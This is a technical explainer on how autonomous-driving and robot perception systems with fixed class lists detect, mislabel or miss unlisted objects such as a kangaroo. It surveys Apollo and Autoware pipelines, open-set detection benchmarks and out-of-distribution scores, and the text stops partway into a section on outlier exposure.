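# How robots with a fixed list of object classes handle objects outside the list

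## What does it mean for a robot to have a fixed list of object classes?

A robot that moves among people and vehicles has to find the objects around it in its sensor data, and most such robots also classify each object. The classes come from a class list, a finite set of categories that developers choose before deploying the recognition software. Some driving systems have three classes on the list, and others have a dozen or more. The software gives every object it finds an object code, a number or label that stands for one class. The programs that forecast movement and choose the robot's path use that code, and in a modular system they usually receive no images.

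If a car's software has only three classes (pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle), a kangaroo on a country road is an unknown object, meaning a real thing that belongs to no class on the list. Lists this short exist in practice. For example, WATonomous' *Prediction Module*, software from a student team at the University of Waterloo in Canada, gets each object's type from the perception stage and forecasts paths for only those three types.

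### From a lidar frame to an object code

Two kinds of model commonly assign the code. A detector draws a box around each object and gives the box a class and a confidence score. A semantic segmentation model gives a class to every pixel of an image, or to every point that a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) returns. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, an undated guide to Baidu's open-source driving platform, describes a lidar pipeline that combines elements of both.

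The frame begins as a cloud of 3D points. The software compares these points with a high-definition map and removes those that lie outside the road surface and junctions, using a grid of 25-centimetre cells. The default margin beyond the mapped edge is zero, so the pipeline does not output a kangaroo standing in the grass as an object until it moves onto the road.

Next the software lays a grid of 512 by 512 cells over the scene, seen from above, and computes eight numbers for each cell, including the number of points and their maximum height. A neural network uses these numbers to predict, for each cell, the probability that it belongs to an object ("objectness"), an arrow towards that object's centre, the object's height, a score that later serves as confidence, and a probability for each of four types (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and unknown). The software discards cells with an objectness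 below 0.5, then clusters the remaining cells whose arrows lead to the same centre.

The software assigns the object's code only at this stage, by averaging the type probabilities over the cluster and picking the highest. Then it deletes clusters with a confidence below 0.1 or with fewer than three points, and fits a box to each remaining cluster.

The pipeline detects whether an object is present before it classifies the object, so it could detect a kangaroo but classify it poorly. This separation is only a partial safeguard, because the network also learns what counts as an object from training examples.

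A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame. It matches new detections to existing tracks by finding the pairing with the smallest total difference. Apollo lists five features for measuring that difference (location, direction, box size, number of points and a histogram), and class is not one of them. The tracker also estimates velocity, so a kangaroo can have a position and a speed whatever its class code.

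In the last step, the software smooths the types, which tend to flicker between frames. It chooses the sequence of types that best fits both the network's probabilities in each frame and the probability of one type changing to another, which the developers estimated from a large number of recorded obstacle tracks. This step is likely to remove a single frame of "unknown" in a long run of "pedestrian".

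### Which later stages read the code

Motion prediction is the step that depends most directly on an object's class. In the settings file shown in Apollo's *How to add a new evaluator in Prediction module*, each entry lists an obstacle type and a status, such as a vehicle on a lane, and the two software components that forecast the path of obstacles matching both.

Autoware, another open-source driving system, similarly ties behaviour to class. An older version of one of its prediction modules treats pedestrians and bicycles as crosswalk users and, according to Autoware, predicts their paths on the assumption that they intend to cross. Another module, which uses a learned model called SIMPL, publishes forecasts only for objects whose labels are on a configurable list. In Autoware's documentation, the default list is vehicle, pedestrian, motorcyclist, cyclist and large vehicle. The module's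 translation table includes "unknown", which is not on the default list. The table has no row for "animal", although Autoware's messages have a code for it.

The planner, which decides where to drive and when to stop, also uses object classes. According to Autoware, the car stops at the stop line when pedestrians or cyclists are on a crosswalk and moves off once they have cleared it. Autoware also sends the planner a point cloud of obstacles that the car must avoid or stop for, and those points have no class. A kangaroo with a useless class code can therefore still be treated as an obstacle, but the planner lacks a class-based forecast of where the animal will be two seconds later.

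### Class lists in use

COCO, an image dataset that many developers use to train and compare detectors, has 80 object classes, ranging from person, car and traffic light to toothbrush. Ten of them are animals, including zebra and giraffe but not kangaroo or deer. The driving dataset nuScenes has labels for 23 kinds of object, including animals, but its organisers merged some classes and dropped others, including animals, to leave ten for the detection benchmark.

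The lists inside driving software look different because programs exchange them as numbers. Autoware's list is in *ObjectClassification*, a message definition for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for passing data between a robot's programs. A Chinese-language tutorial, *Planning的输入和输出* ("Inputs and outputs of Planning"), reproduces Apollo's list. A third list is in NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, which documents the chipmaker's software kit for vehicles.

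| Code | Apollo | Autoware | DriveWorks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | unknown | car |
| 1 | unknown, movable | car | traffic sign |
| 2 | unknown, unmovable | truck | bicycle |
| 3 | pedestrian | bus | pedestrian |
| 4 | bicycle | trailer | traffic light |
| 5 | vehicle | motorcycle | curb |
| 6 | – | bicycle | other |
| 7 | – | pedestrian | unknown |
| 8 | – | animal | – |
| 9 | – | hazard | – |
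| 10 | – | over-drivable | – |
| 11 | – | under-drivable | – |

The class numbers are arbitrary. For example, 3 means pedestrian in Apollo and bus in Autoware. The boundaries between classes are partly arbitrary too. Apollo's "bicycle" class includes motorbikes, and its "vehicle" class includes both passenger cars and trucks. This makes "vehicle" a coarse class, which is a class that contains several finer ones. Developers can arrange such classes in a class hierarchy, a tree in which car, truck and bus sit below "vehicle". Autoware's last three codes describe how an object affects the car, rather than what kind of object it is. They mark objects that are dangerous, that the car can drive over (such as a leaf), or that it can drive under (such as an overpass).

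Of the three, only Autoware's list has a class that covers the kangaroo, "animal" (code 8). But the message file only defines the code, which stays unused unless somebody has also trained a detector to output "animal".

### How a list becomes fixed, and what it takes to extend it

Recognition software of this kind learns from labelled examples, so each class begins as a written instruction to annotators. The instruction for "cyclist", for example, has to specify whether a person pushing a bicycle counts. Annotators then mark every instance in a large number of frames. Examples of common objects accumulate quickly, but a fleet may record only a handful of examples of a rare object in months of driving, which is a good reason to merge rare objects into a broader class or leave them out.

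Adding one class to the list adds little to a network's workload. Telling many similar things apart, at a distance and in real time, is harder and can require a larger network or finer images than the robot's computer can process. Models that accept any text label loosen the limits of a fixed list, but according to *Data collection from highways* (Lopes, Lira and colleagues, 2026), they need orders of magnitude more computation than small roadside computers can provide.

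Testing also helps keep the list fixed, because rare objects are hard to test. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a detector misses fewer than one kangaroo in a hundred. Even if the detector never fails, the developer needs about 300 independent encounters, because a detector that missed one in a hundred would still have just under a 5% chance of succeeding 299 times in a row. Repeated frames of the same animal don't count as independent encounters. A car can encounter 300 pedestrians in a day of city driving, but kangaroos are much rarer.

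Adding a class name to the list is easy. The project history of Autoware's *ObjectClassification.idl*, from an earlier generation of its messages, shows that a developer added a bus class in a single change on 16 November 2021. Preparing the training data and testing the detector take more work. Annotators need examples of the new class, and they also have to go back through the old examples to mark any objects that belong to it. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) points out that training teaches a detector to find the listed classes and to ignore all other objects along with the background. If the new class is kangaroo, for example, every unmarked kangaroo in the old data helps train the detector to ignore kangaroos. Retraining also changes how the network handles the old classes, so the developer has to test those again.

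After that, developers must update every program that reads the code to handle the new entry, and these updates do not always happen together. Autoware has an adapter that translates radar labels into perception labels. According to its documentation, the adapter treats "hazard" as an invalid perception label and converts it to "unknown", but the message definition lists "hazard" as code 9, so one of the two is probably out of date. By default, the adapter also changes the radar labels "motorcycle" and "bicycle" to "car", because radar often mislabels distant cars as motorcycles or bicycles. This correction is sensible for most traffic, but it also relabels a real motorcycle as a car when the radar had identified it correctly.

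### What "unknown" can mean

Several of these lists have a code for "unknown". Because programs produce this code in quite different ways, it often doesn't mean that the robot has noticed something unfamiliar, though a planner that receives it might assume so.

In Apollo's lidar network, "unknown" is a catch-all class that the network learned from examples, just as it learned vehicle, pedestrian and bicyclist. The network gives each object the class with the highest probability. It labels a kangaroo "unknown" if the kangaroo resembles the catch-all examples more than it resembles a pedestrian. It may not, since those examples may have been mostly bushes and traffic cones.

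A program can also write "unknown" when its best guess is weak. Autoware's message allows for this by including a probability between 0 and 1 beside the label. Many detectors instead delete weak guesses. Montoya and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which the developer picks the confidence threshold that gives the best detection score on the known classes, and the detector discards everything below it. The developer doesn't consider unknown objects when choosing the threshold, so a kangaroo with a low score may produce no message at all.

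The remaining option is class-agnostic detection, which uses geometry to find objects or obstacles without identifying them. Autoware removes the ground and stray points from the lidar cloud and treats what is left as obstacles. Lopes and colleagues, who count traffic with fixed roadside cameras, subtract a slowly updated background image from each frame and keep whatever has changed, provided that its size and proportions are plausible. Their system has no object model or training set, and they can adapt it to another kind of object by changing two or three numbers. A moving robot cannot use this method unmodified, because the whole background changes when the camera moves.

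An obstacle found by geometry comes with information but no class name. One ROS message format divides "unknown" into small, medium and big, and has a separate field for whether any program has classified the object. NVIDIA distinguishes "other" from "unknown", presumably to separate objects the software recognised as none of the listed classes from objects it could not classify. Autoware uses a single code, 0, for all of these cases. The code also covers "hazard", which the radar adapter cannot translate, and labels that no program filled in, because an empty number field in a ROS message reads as zero.

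### Closed-set and open-set recognition

Closed-set recognition assumes that every object belongs to a class on the list. This assumption is often built into the way a classifier calculates probabilities. The classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a kangaroo's logits are 2.0 for pedestrian, 0.5 for cyclist and 0.1 for vehicle. The probabilities are then 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. They add up to 1 whatever the object is, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Some detectors score each class independently, so all the scores can be low at once, but an object whose scores all fall below the detection threshold may not be reported at all.

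An open-set recognition system may also answer "unknown". *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) defines the task for a model that trains on K classes and later faces N, of which N − K are new. The model must correctly name objects from the K classes and flag the rest. For the car on the country road, K is 3, and nobody can say what N is.

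*Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025) describes the aim of a related field, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, as recognising data that lies beyond a system's training experience. Such data may show semantic shift, where the object is of a new kind, like the kangaroo. It may also show covariate shift, where a known kind of object looks different, like a pedestrian in heavy snowfall when all the training images came from a Californian summer. The robot should report the kangaroo as unknown but still report the snow-covered pedestrian as a pedestrian.

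Experiments can easily confuse a new kind of object with a change in how the images were taken. According to Salehi and colleagues, open-set researchers usually hold back some classes of one dataset to serve as unknowns, while out-of-distribution (OOD) researchers typically take theirs from another dataset. If the known objects come from dashboard cameras and the unknown ones, such as kangaroos, come from holiday photographs, a method can score well by detecting the change of camera instead of the unfamiliar objects.

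Unknown objects also vary in how much they resemble the classes on the list, from near unknowns, which resemble a known class, to far unknowns, which resemble none. Montoya and colleagues used this distinction to build test sets around Pascal VOC, an older image collection with 20 classes. They counted fox, bear, leopard and zebra as near because Pascal VOC includes dog, cat, horse and cow. They sorted the images partly by category name and partly by hand, then used CLIP, a model that converts images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar numbers, to compare the resulting sets. For a detector trained on the driving dataset BDD100k, they found that everyday images from other collections were even more distant and called them "farther".

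How near an unknown object is thus depends on the list. The kangaroo is near for a detector that has learned COCO's ten animal classes. For the car with three classes, it is far in meaning because it is neither a person nor a machine. However, an upright animal about as tall as an adult can produce much the same lidar outline as a pedestrian.

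## What does the robot report when it meets an object outside the list?

The car with three classes has no correct code for a kangaroo. Its detector may give the animal one of the three codes, often with high confidence, or treat it as background and report nothing. It may also draw several boxes on the one animal, perhaps with different classes, or change the class from one frame to the next. In a single encounter, the detector may report nothing at 80 metres, "cyclist" at 50 and "pedestrian" at 30.

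Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes are errors. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* that a detector should find the listed objects and reject everything else. By that standard, labelling an unlisted elephant "cow" is an error, but overlooking it is correct. Montoya and colleagues argue that overlooking an unknown object can be as hazardous as misclassifying it. Their standard suits a robot better, because a robot can still collide with an object that its detector ignores.

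Wrong codes can also come from known objects or plain background. Dhamija and colleagues show a detector misclassifying a known object under unusual imaging conditions, such as snow or rain, and reporting a stretch of plain background as a train with a confidence of 0.86. A planner that receives "pedestrian, 0.9" cannot determine from the number whether the label is wrong or, if so, what kind of mistake it is.

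### Why an unfamiliar object can get a confident class

Softmax discards some of the evidence when it turns logits into probabilities. Suppose a pedestrian produces logits of 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for vehicle, while the kangaroo produces −1, −4 and −5. The kangaroo's low logits mean the network has found little sign of any listed class, but softmax gives both objects the same probabilities, about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02.

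For the pedestrian, the exponentials of the logits are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and 54.6 is 94% of their sum. For the kangaroo, they are 0.368, 0.018 and 0.007, and 0.368 is also 94% of the sum. Each of the kangaroo's logits is 5 lower than the pedestrian's, which multiplies every exponential by *e* to the power of −5. This factor cancels when each exponential is divided by the sum. Only the gaps between logits affect the result, so it doesn't reflect the kangaroo's weaker evidence for every class.

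Many detectors therefore add a background class, which can take probability away from the listed classes. If the kangaroo's background logit is 2, its pedestrian probability drops from 0.94 to 0.05, but if the logit is −3, the probability drops only to 0.83. The background class works only when the network classifies the unfamiliar object as background, and as Dhamija and colleagues point out, no dataset can include examples of every object that a detector should reject.

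According to the same paper, detectors compare the probability of each known class separately with a threshold. They don't choose the most probable class overall, because the background probability can exceed that of the right class even for known objects. A region with probabilities of 0.6 for background and 0.35 for pedestrian can therefore still be reported as a pedestrian if the threshold is 0.3.

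Detectors that score each class independently can replace softmax with a sigmoid, which turns a logit *z* into 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). The pedestrian's logits then become 0.98, 0.73 and 0.50, and the kangaroo's become 0.27, 0.02 and 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would report nothing for the kangaroo instead of calling it a pedestrian.

This preserves the low scores, but an unfamiliar object may not get low scores to begin with. Each sigmoid classifier learns a boundary between its class and the rest, and it can give a high score to any object on its class's side of the boundary, even one far from every training example. RetinaNet, a widely used detector with sigmoid outputs, makes such errors. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, tested it alongside Faster R-CNN, a softmax detector that first proposes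 regions likely to contain an object and then classifies them. They removed every training image that contained any of five of Pascal VOC's 20 classes. Both detectors then assigned known classes to objects from the five missing ones. In one of the paper's pictures, Faster R-CNN labels sheep as cow and horse, with confidences between 90% and 98%.

YOLO detectors add an objectness score, which their developers described as the probability that a region contains a *known* object. Dhamija and colleagues found that this score is also high for many unknown objects. It may help a YOLO detector detect an unknown object, but the class scores still cover only the classes on the list.

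### Why the detector may report nothing

When a robot fails to report an object, the most direct cause is that training teaches its detector to ignore unlabelled objects. Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021) also note this in *Towards Open World Object Detection*. Suppose annotators have marked only pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles in a collection of street scenes. Whenever the detector draws a box around a wheelie bin, the training procedure counts an error and adjusts the network to score such regions lower. After training on thousands of scenes, the detector gives wheelie bins low scores for every class.

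A kangaroo that appears in none of the training images is a different case, because training has not taught the detector to give it low scores. Miller and colleagues (2021) use the term "open-set error" only for mistakes about objects of this second kind. The way training works suggests that a detector trained on Australian roads with unlabelled kangaroos is more likely to miss one than a detector trained in California, but the paper does not compare the two cases directly.

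According to Montoya and colleagues, a detector typically produces roughly 1,000 candidate boxes for an image. The confidence threshold then removes many of them. If the kangaroo's highest score is 0.45, for pedestrian, and the threshold is 0.5, the planner receives no box for the kangaroo.

Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would recover the box, but the label would still be "pedestrian", and more false boxes would get through elsewhere in the image. Raising the threshold removes mislabelled objects but also removes correct detections of known ones. In the 2021 experiment with five hidden classes, Miller and colleagues found that a threshold strict enough to remove 95% of the mislabelled unknowns kept only 47% of Faster R-CNN's correct detections and 32% of RetinaNet's.

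With an ordinary threshold, the detector often reports nothing. Montoya and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN on pictures that an older benchmark uses as a source of unknown objects. After training on the driving dataset BDD100k, the detector returned no boxes for 59% of the pictures from Open Images, a large photo collection, and 45% of those from COCO. After training on Pascal VOC, which covers more everyday objects, it returned no boxes for 27% of the Open Images pictures and 36% of the COCO ones.

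### Several boxes, or a class that keeps changing

A detector evaluates many overlapping regions of an image separately. One region may cover the whole kangaroo and another only its upright torso. Because these look different, they can get different classes. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. But many implementations run this step separately for each class, so a "pedestrian" box does not delete a "cyclist" box on the same animal.

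The best-known picture in Dhamija and colleagues' paper shows this kind of mixed output from Faster R-CNN, trained on Pascal VOC's 20 classes. In a scene with elephants, it reports a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with a score of 0.93. The class probabilities for one region cannot add up to more than 1, so the two labels must come from different regions.

Lidar software can split an object in another way. Apollo's pipeline groups grid cells whose arrows meet. If an unfamiliar object is much longer than anything in training, such as a tractor towing farm machinery, the arrows might meet at two centres. The software would then create two objects, possibly with different codes.

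The reported class can change over time if two logits are close together. Logits of 1.1 for pedestrian, 1.0 for cyclist and −1 for vehicle give probabilities of 0.49, 0.45 and 0.06, so the label is "pedestrian". If the kangaroo hops and the cyclist logit rises to 1.2, the probabilities become 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, and the label changes to "cyclist" although the network's output has barely changed. Similarly, the whole box appears and disappears if its score hovers around the threshold. Unknown objects are probably more prone to these changes, because the network has not been trained to give any one class a clearly higher logit for them. The labels of known objects can also change. In 2018, the software of an Uber test car repeatedly changed its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle before the car struck and killed her in Tempe, Arizona.

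There is much less evidence on splitting and flickering than on mislabelling. The experiments described here score images one at a time, so they don't measure how often an object's class changes from one image to the next. The usual scoring rule also hides splits. A box counts as a match only if the area it shares with the labelled object is at least half of the area the two cover together. A tight box on the front 40% of an animal scores 0.4. If no other box fits better, the benchmark counts the animal as ignored, even though a robot would have received a box and a class.

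### The first measurements

*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) was one of the earliest attempts to count these errors. They fine-tuned a detector called SSD on COCO and ran it on 30,000 computer-rendered images of 1,000 indoor scenes. The scenes contained 182 types of object, 100 of which had no counterpart among COCO's 80 classes.

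At the setting that gave the best balance of missed objects and false reports, the standard detector made 18,331 open-set errors, or about 0.6 per image. This total is hard to interpret because it may include boxes on walls and floors as well as on unknown objects. The paper counts any box that is given a known class but does not sufficiently overlap a known object. The detector also found only 16.5% of the known objects, perhaps because rendered rooms look different from COCO's photographs.

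Miller and colleagues also tested the detector on 75 images taken by a robot driving around their university campus. In one image, SSD drew four bounding boxes on a shelf of drinks and labelled each one "refrigerator". The label is a sensible guess in a shop, but a robot that acted on it might look for a door to open.

Three years later, Dhamija and colleagues proposed the first test procedure designed for open-set detection and compared several types of detector. They concluded that training with a background class had not solved the problem. But Joseph and colleagues, summarizing those results, reported that Faster R-CNN, which has such a class, handled unknown objects better than RetinaNet and YOLO.

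Joseph and colleagues measured how much unknown objects reduce a detector's score on the classes it knows. They used mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are right. A Faster R-CNN trained on Pascal VOC scored 81.9 on that dataset's test images. When the team added an equal number of COCO images with unknown objects, the score fell to 77.1. The known objects were no harder to find, so the drop came from false reports in the added images.

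In the same paper, Faster R-CNN with only the Pascal VOC classes on its list labelled unknown objects as known classes 13,396 times. A reference detector that also had labels for the unknown classes still made 7,080 such errors. A longer list would thus have left roughly half of the mislabelling, because detectors also confuse classes they have learned.

### How similarity changes the outcome

Counts of mislabelled objects leave out those that the detector missed. Montoya and colleagues measured both mislabelled and missed objects in their 2025 benchmark, FindMeIfYouCan, which contains 7,767 images from COCO and Open Images. They removed images that contained known classes, partly by hand, because the older benchmark had included some with people and dining tables. For each labelled unknown object, they recorded whether the detector gave it a known class, flagged it as unknown or produced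 no matching box.

Four detectors were tested: Faster R-CNN, VOS (a version of Faster R-CNN also trained on synthetic outliers), YOLOv8 and RT-DETR (a newer, transformer-based design). Detectors trained on Pascal VOC were tested on the near and far unknowns, and those trained on BDD100k were tested on the "farther" ones.

The paper gives these results only for detectors combined with a method for flagging unknown objects. The table below uses methods that flagged at most 3% of the unknown objects, so the results are close to those of the detector alone. Each cell gives the percentage of unknown objects that the detector assigned to a known class, first for COCO images and then for Open Images. The detectors ignored nearly all the rest.

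| Detector | Near | Far | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 45 / 35 | 21 / 13 | 4 / 4 |
| Faster R-CNN (VOS) | 50 / 37 | 23 / 14 | 5 / 6 |
| YOLOv8 | 44 / 34 | 23 / 16 | 5 / 5 |
| RT-DETR | 24 / 32 | 8 / 16 | 29 / 21 |

A detector is about two to three times as likely to label a near unknown as a known class as it is a far one. Shared features probably explain the difference. A zebra has the outline, legs and coat that help a detector find a horse, so the detector draws a box around it and gives "horse" the highest class score. A far unknown has fewer of these features, so the detector often produces no box that passes the threshold.

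Even so, the detectors gave no label to at least half of the near unknowns in every test, and to roughly three-quarters or more of the far unknowns. At the thresholds that Montoya and colleagues used, an elephant would more typically have gone unlabelled than been labelled "cow", the standard example of this subject.

A score that flags suspicious detections relabels some of these boxes as unknown, but it cannot recover an object that has no box. For the standard Faster R-CNN on near unknowns from COCO, the most successful score cut the mislabelled share from about 45% to 14% and flagged 26% as unknown. The detector still ignored about 60%. Averaged over all detectors and methods, about 14% of near unknowns and between 3% and 9% of farther ones were flagged.

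The difference between near and far unknowns is the best supported of these findings. It appears with all four detectors and in both image collections, and each comparison uses the same trained detector on both groups. But the grouping is rough. Besides animals, the near group for COCO includes forks, carrots and bowls, which the team counted as close to Pascal VOC's "dining table".

The "farther" column is weaker evidence about similarity, because the training data changed along with the distance. The detectors trained on BDD100k were less accurate on their own classes, with mean average precision between 31 and 33, compared with 49 to 70 for those trained on Pascal VOC. They were also trained on street scenes but tested on kitchens and living rooms, so unfamiliar scenes may explain some of the cases where they reported nothing. RT-DETR did not follow the pattern on COCO images, where it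 mislabelled 29% of the farther unknowns and 24% of the near ones.

The exact percentages would not apply to a robot. They depend on the confidence threshold, and they come from single photographs, whereas a robot gets many views of an object as it approaches and often has lidar as well. A driving detector may also meet an unfamiliar object in a familiar scene, such as a kangaroo on a road, whereas in everyday photographs of kitchens and zoo animals the scene would be unfamiliar to it too.

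## Can it tell that something it has detected is not on the list?

If the detector draws a box around a kangaroo and labels it "pedestrian", the robot's software can still reject that label. It computes a score for the box, meant to be high for familiar objects and low for unfamiliar ones, and changes the label to "unknown" if the score is below a threshold. An object that the detector overlooked has no box, so it never gets a score.

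### Open space risk

A classifier that measures only height could learn from pedestrians between 1.4 and 2 metres tall and dogs up to 1 metre. If it put the boundary halfway between the two groups, at 1.2 metres, it would label everything taller a pedestrian, including a 5-metre giraffe, because it had no training examples of anything taller than the pedestrians to set an upper limit.

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, called the region far from any training example open space. They defined open space risk as the share of a class's territory that lies there:

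*R*ₒ(*f*) = ∫ₒ *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫ₛ *f*(*x*) d*x*

Here *f*(*x*) is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere. The upper integral covers the open space that the classifier assigns to the class. The lower integral covers a large ball, S, that contains this open space and the class's training examples. Using a ball keeps the volumes finite.

In the height example, if S runs from 0 to 10 metres and heights within 10 centimetres of the training pedestrians' heights count as familiar, the classifier labels 8.8 metres of this range "pedestrian". Of these, 8 metres are open space, so the risk is 8/8.8, or 0.91. With an upper limit of 2.2 metres, the class covers 1 metre, of which 0.2 is open space, and the risk falls to 0.2.

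A classifier could bring the risk to zero by accepting only near-copies of its training examples, but it would then reject many real pedestrians. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise *R*ₒ(*f*) + *λR*ₑ(*f*), where *R*ₑ is the ordinary error on the training data and *λ* sets how much that error counts. Their classifier does this by adding a second boundary on the far side of the class, much like the upper height limit.

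A kangaroo 1.6 metres tall is in the middle of the height range for pedestrians, so its height alone doesn't put it in open space. Other traits, such as its tail, could distinguish it from pedestrians, but only if the network's features preserve them.

### Scores computed from the logits

The oldest standard score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the class the model ranks highest. In the earlier example, it was 0.94 for both the pedestrian's logits (4, 1, 0) and the kangaroo's (−1, −4, −5).

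The maximum logit avoids this by skipping softmax. It is 4 for the pedestrian and −1 for the kangaroo, so any threshold in between separates them. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) recommends this score because networks tend to produce weaker features for unfamiliar objects, and softmax removes much of that difference.

A third score uses all the logits:

log(*e*^*z*₁ + *e*^*z*₂ + … + *e*^*z*ₖ)

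Researchers call the negative of the log-sum-exp the energy. The log-sum-exp is about 4.07 for the pedestrian and −0.93 for the kangaroo. It exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K, where K is the number of classes. For three classes that is 1.10, so the two scores can't differ much on a short list.

The scores can also conflict for known objects. A person pushing a bicycle might produce logits of 4 for pedestrian, 4 for cyclist and 0 for vehicle. The maximum softmax probability drops to 0.50, which could cause the software to reject the box, while the maximum logit stays at 4 and the log-sum-exp rises to 4.70. The maximum logit and log-sum-exp are right here, because the person belongs on the list and only the class is in doubt. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that uncertainty-based methods confuse doubt about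 which listed class an object belongs to with the object being off the list.

Evidential networks try to separate them by treating each output as an amount of evidence for a class. If *e*ᵢ is the evidence for class *i*, the uncertainty is

*u* = K / (K + *e*₁ + … + *e*ₖ)

and equals 1 when there is no evidence for anything. One way to get non-negative evidence is to take the exponentials of the logits. The pedestrian then has 58.3 units in total and an uncertainty of 0.05, and the kangaroo has 0.39 units and an uncertainty of 0.88.

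With that choice, *u* depends only on the sum of the exponentials, so it ranks objects in the same order as energy does. Any advantage over energy must come from the training, which penalises evidence for wrong classes. But if all the training objects are on the list, the network is never trained on an object for which it should produce no evidence.

None of these scores helps if the kangaroo produces (4, 1, 0), just as a pedestrian does.

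### Distance from the training examples

Before it computes logits, a network describes each object with a feature vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Objects of one class tend to form a cluster. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new vector *v* is from the nearest cluster, allowing for the cluster's shape:

*d*² = min over classes of (*v* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*v* − *μ*)

In this formula, *μ* is the average vector of a class and *Σ* is the covariance, which describes how widely the features spread in each direction. If the spread is 2 units in one direction and 0.5 in another, a vector 2 units from the average has a *d*² of 1 if it lies in the first direction and 16 if it lies in the second. A simpler alternative, the nearest-neighbour score, uses the distance to the closest training examples and requires no assumption about the cluster's shape.

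Li and colleagues point out that distance can also be misleading, because an object on the list can still be far from the training features. For example, a pedestrian in heavy snow may have features far from every cluster that a network learned in California.

### How well the scores separate known from unknown

Researchers usually report two numbers. One is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen known object scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Suppose three known objects score 4, 3 and 1, and two unknown objects score 2 and −1. The known object scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

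The false-positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95, is the percentage of unknown objects that the software accepts as known when its threshold is set so that 95% of known objects keep their class. These errors are called false positives because "positive" here means "known". At this threshold, the software labels one known object in twenty "unknown". The share of a robot's "unknown" labels that are wrong also depends on how often it meets unknown objects.

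The table combines results from three papers. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) test classifiers trained on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes. Their figures are almost identical for the scores that both report, so their rows can be compared. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) tests Faster R-CNN trained on the driving dataset BDD100K, with everyday COCO objects as the unknowns. Each cell gives AUROC (higher is better) and then FPR95 (lower is better), both in per cent.

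| Score | ImageNet, near unknowns | ImageNet, far unknowns | Driving detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76 / 66 | 85 / 51 | 76 / 81 |
| Maximum logit | 76 / 68 | 90 / 38 | – |
| Energy | 76 / 69 | 89 / 38 | 77 / 60 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55 / 85 | 74 / 63 | 88 / 57 |
| Nearest neighbours | – | – | 90 / 43 |
| PLUM (Lee and colleagues) | – | – | 95 / 24 |

Maximum-logit and energy scores clearly beat softmax scores on far unknowns but not on near ones. A near unknown can share enough features with a listed class to get a high logit for that class.

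The Mahalanobis distance is barely better than guessing on unknown objects that resemble the ImageNet classes, but it beats the energy score in the driving test. When Lee and colleagues applied it to a detector trained on Pascal VOC, its AUROC was 55% to 58%. A developer therefore can't assume that the best score on one dataset will work well on another.

Lee and colleagues traced part of this inconsistency to the size of the box. The same object gives a different feature vector in a small box than in a large one. When they set a single distance threshold on BDD100K to reject 5% of known objects, it rejected between 0% and 37%, depending on the size of the box and whether it touched the edge of the image. Small boxes and boxes at the edge were rejected too often. On a road, those would include distant pedestrians and people stepping in from the side.

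The PLUM method ranks each box only against known boxes of similar size and with the same contact with the image edge. To calculate the rank from *n* reference boxes, the software counts those that score no higher than the new box, adds 1, and divides the total by *n* + 1. It rejects a box whose rank is below 0.05. The method narrowed the range of false rejections to between 2.6% and 5.8%. In one example, Faster R-CNN labelled a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96, but the giraffe's box had a rank of 0.002, compared with 0.92 for a real horse. The method still accepted a zebra that looked more like a horse.

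The method's performance also depended on which layer the features came from. On Pascal VOC, it reached an AUROC of 93% with features from the last stage of the backbone, the network's general image-processing part, but 65% with features from the last layer before the class scores. Lee and colleagues explain that the later layers serve only to recognise the listed classes, so they don't have to preserve what makes other objects different.

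The known and unknown objects in these detector tests come from different photo collections, so Lee and colleagues also scored boxes that contained only background. If the type of photograph did not affect the score, the AUROC on these boxes would be 50%. It stayed within 6 points of that for the driving detector but reached 73.5% in one Pascal VOC test.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) took their unknown objects from ImageNet itself instead of from another collection. They gathered 655 validation photographs that show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, although its annotators had labelled each photograph with one. For example, a photograph of a Denison barb, a small fish, was labelled "electric ray".

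They combined eight classifiers with 21 rejection scores. Even with the best score for each classifier, FPR95 was between 64% and 80%. One of the strongest classifiers wrongly accepted 65% of these photographs, compared with 17% on NINCO, one of the two near sets used for the table. The new photographs are harder than a random sample of unknown objects because human checkers had accepted them under the wrong label. They are close to a worst case, but a robot that meets an animal resembling a listed one faces a similar problem.

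### Training with outlier examples

A developer can also show the network objects outside the list during training. This is called outlier exposure, and its usual form adds a second term to the training loss:

loss = loss on known objects + *λ* × loss on outliers

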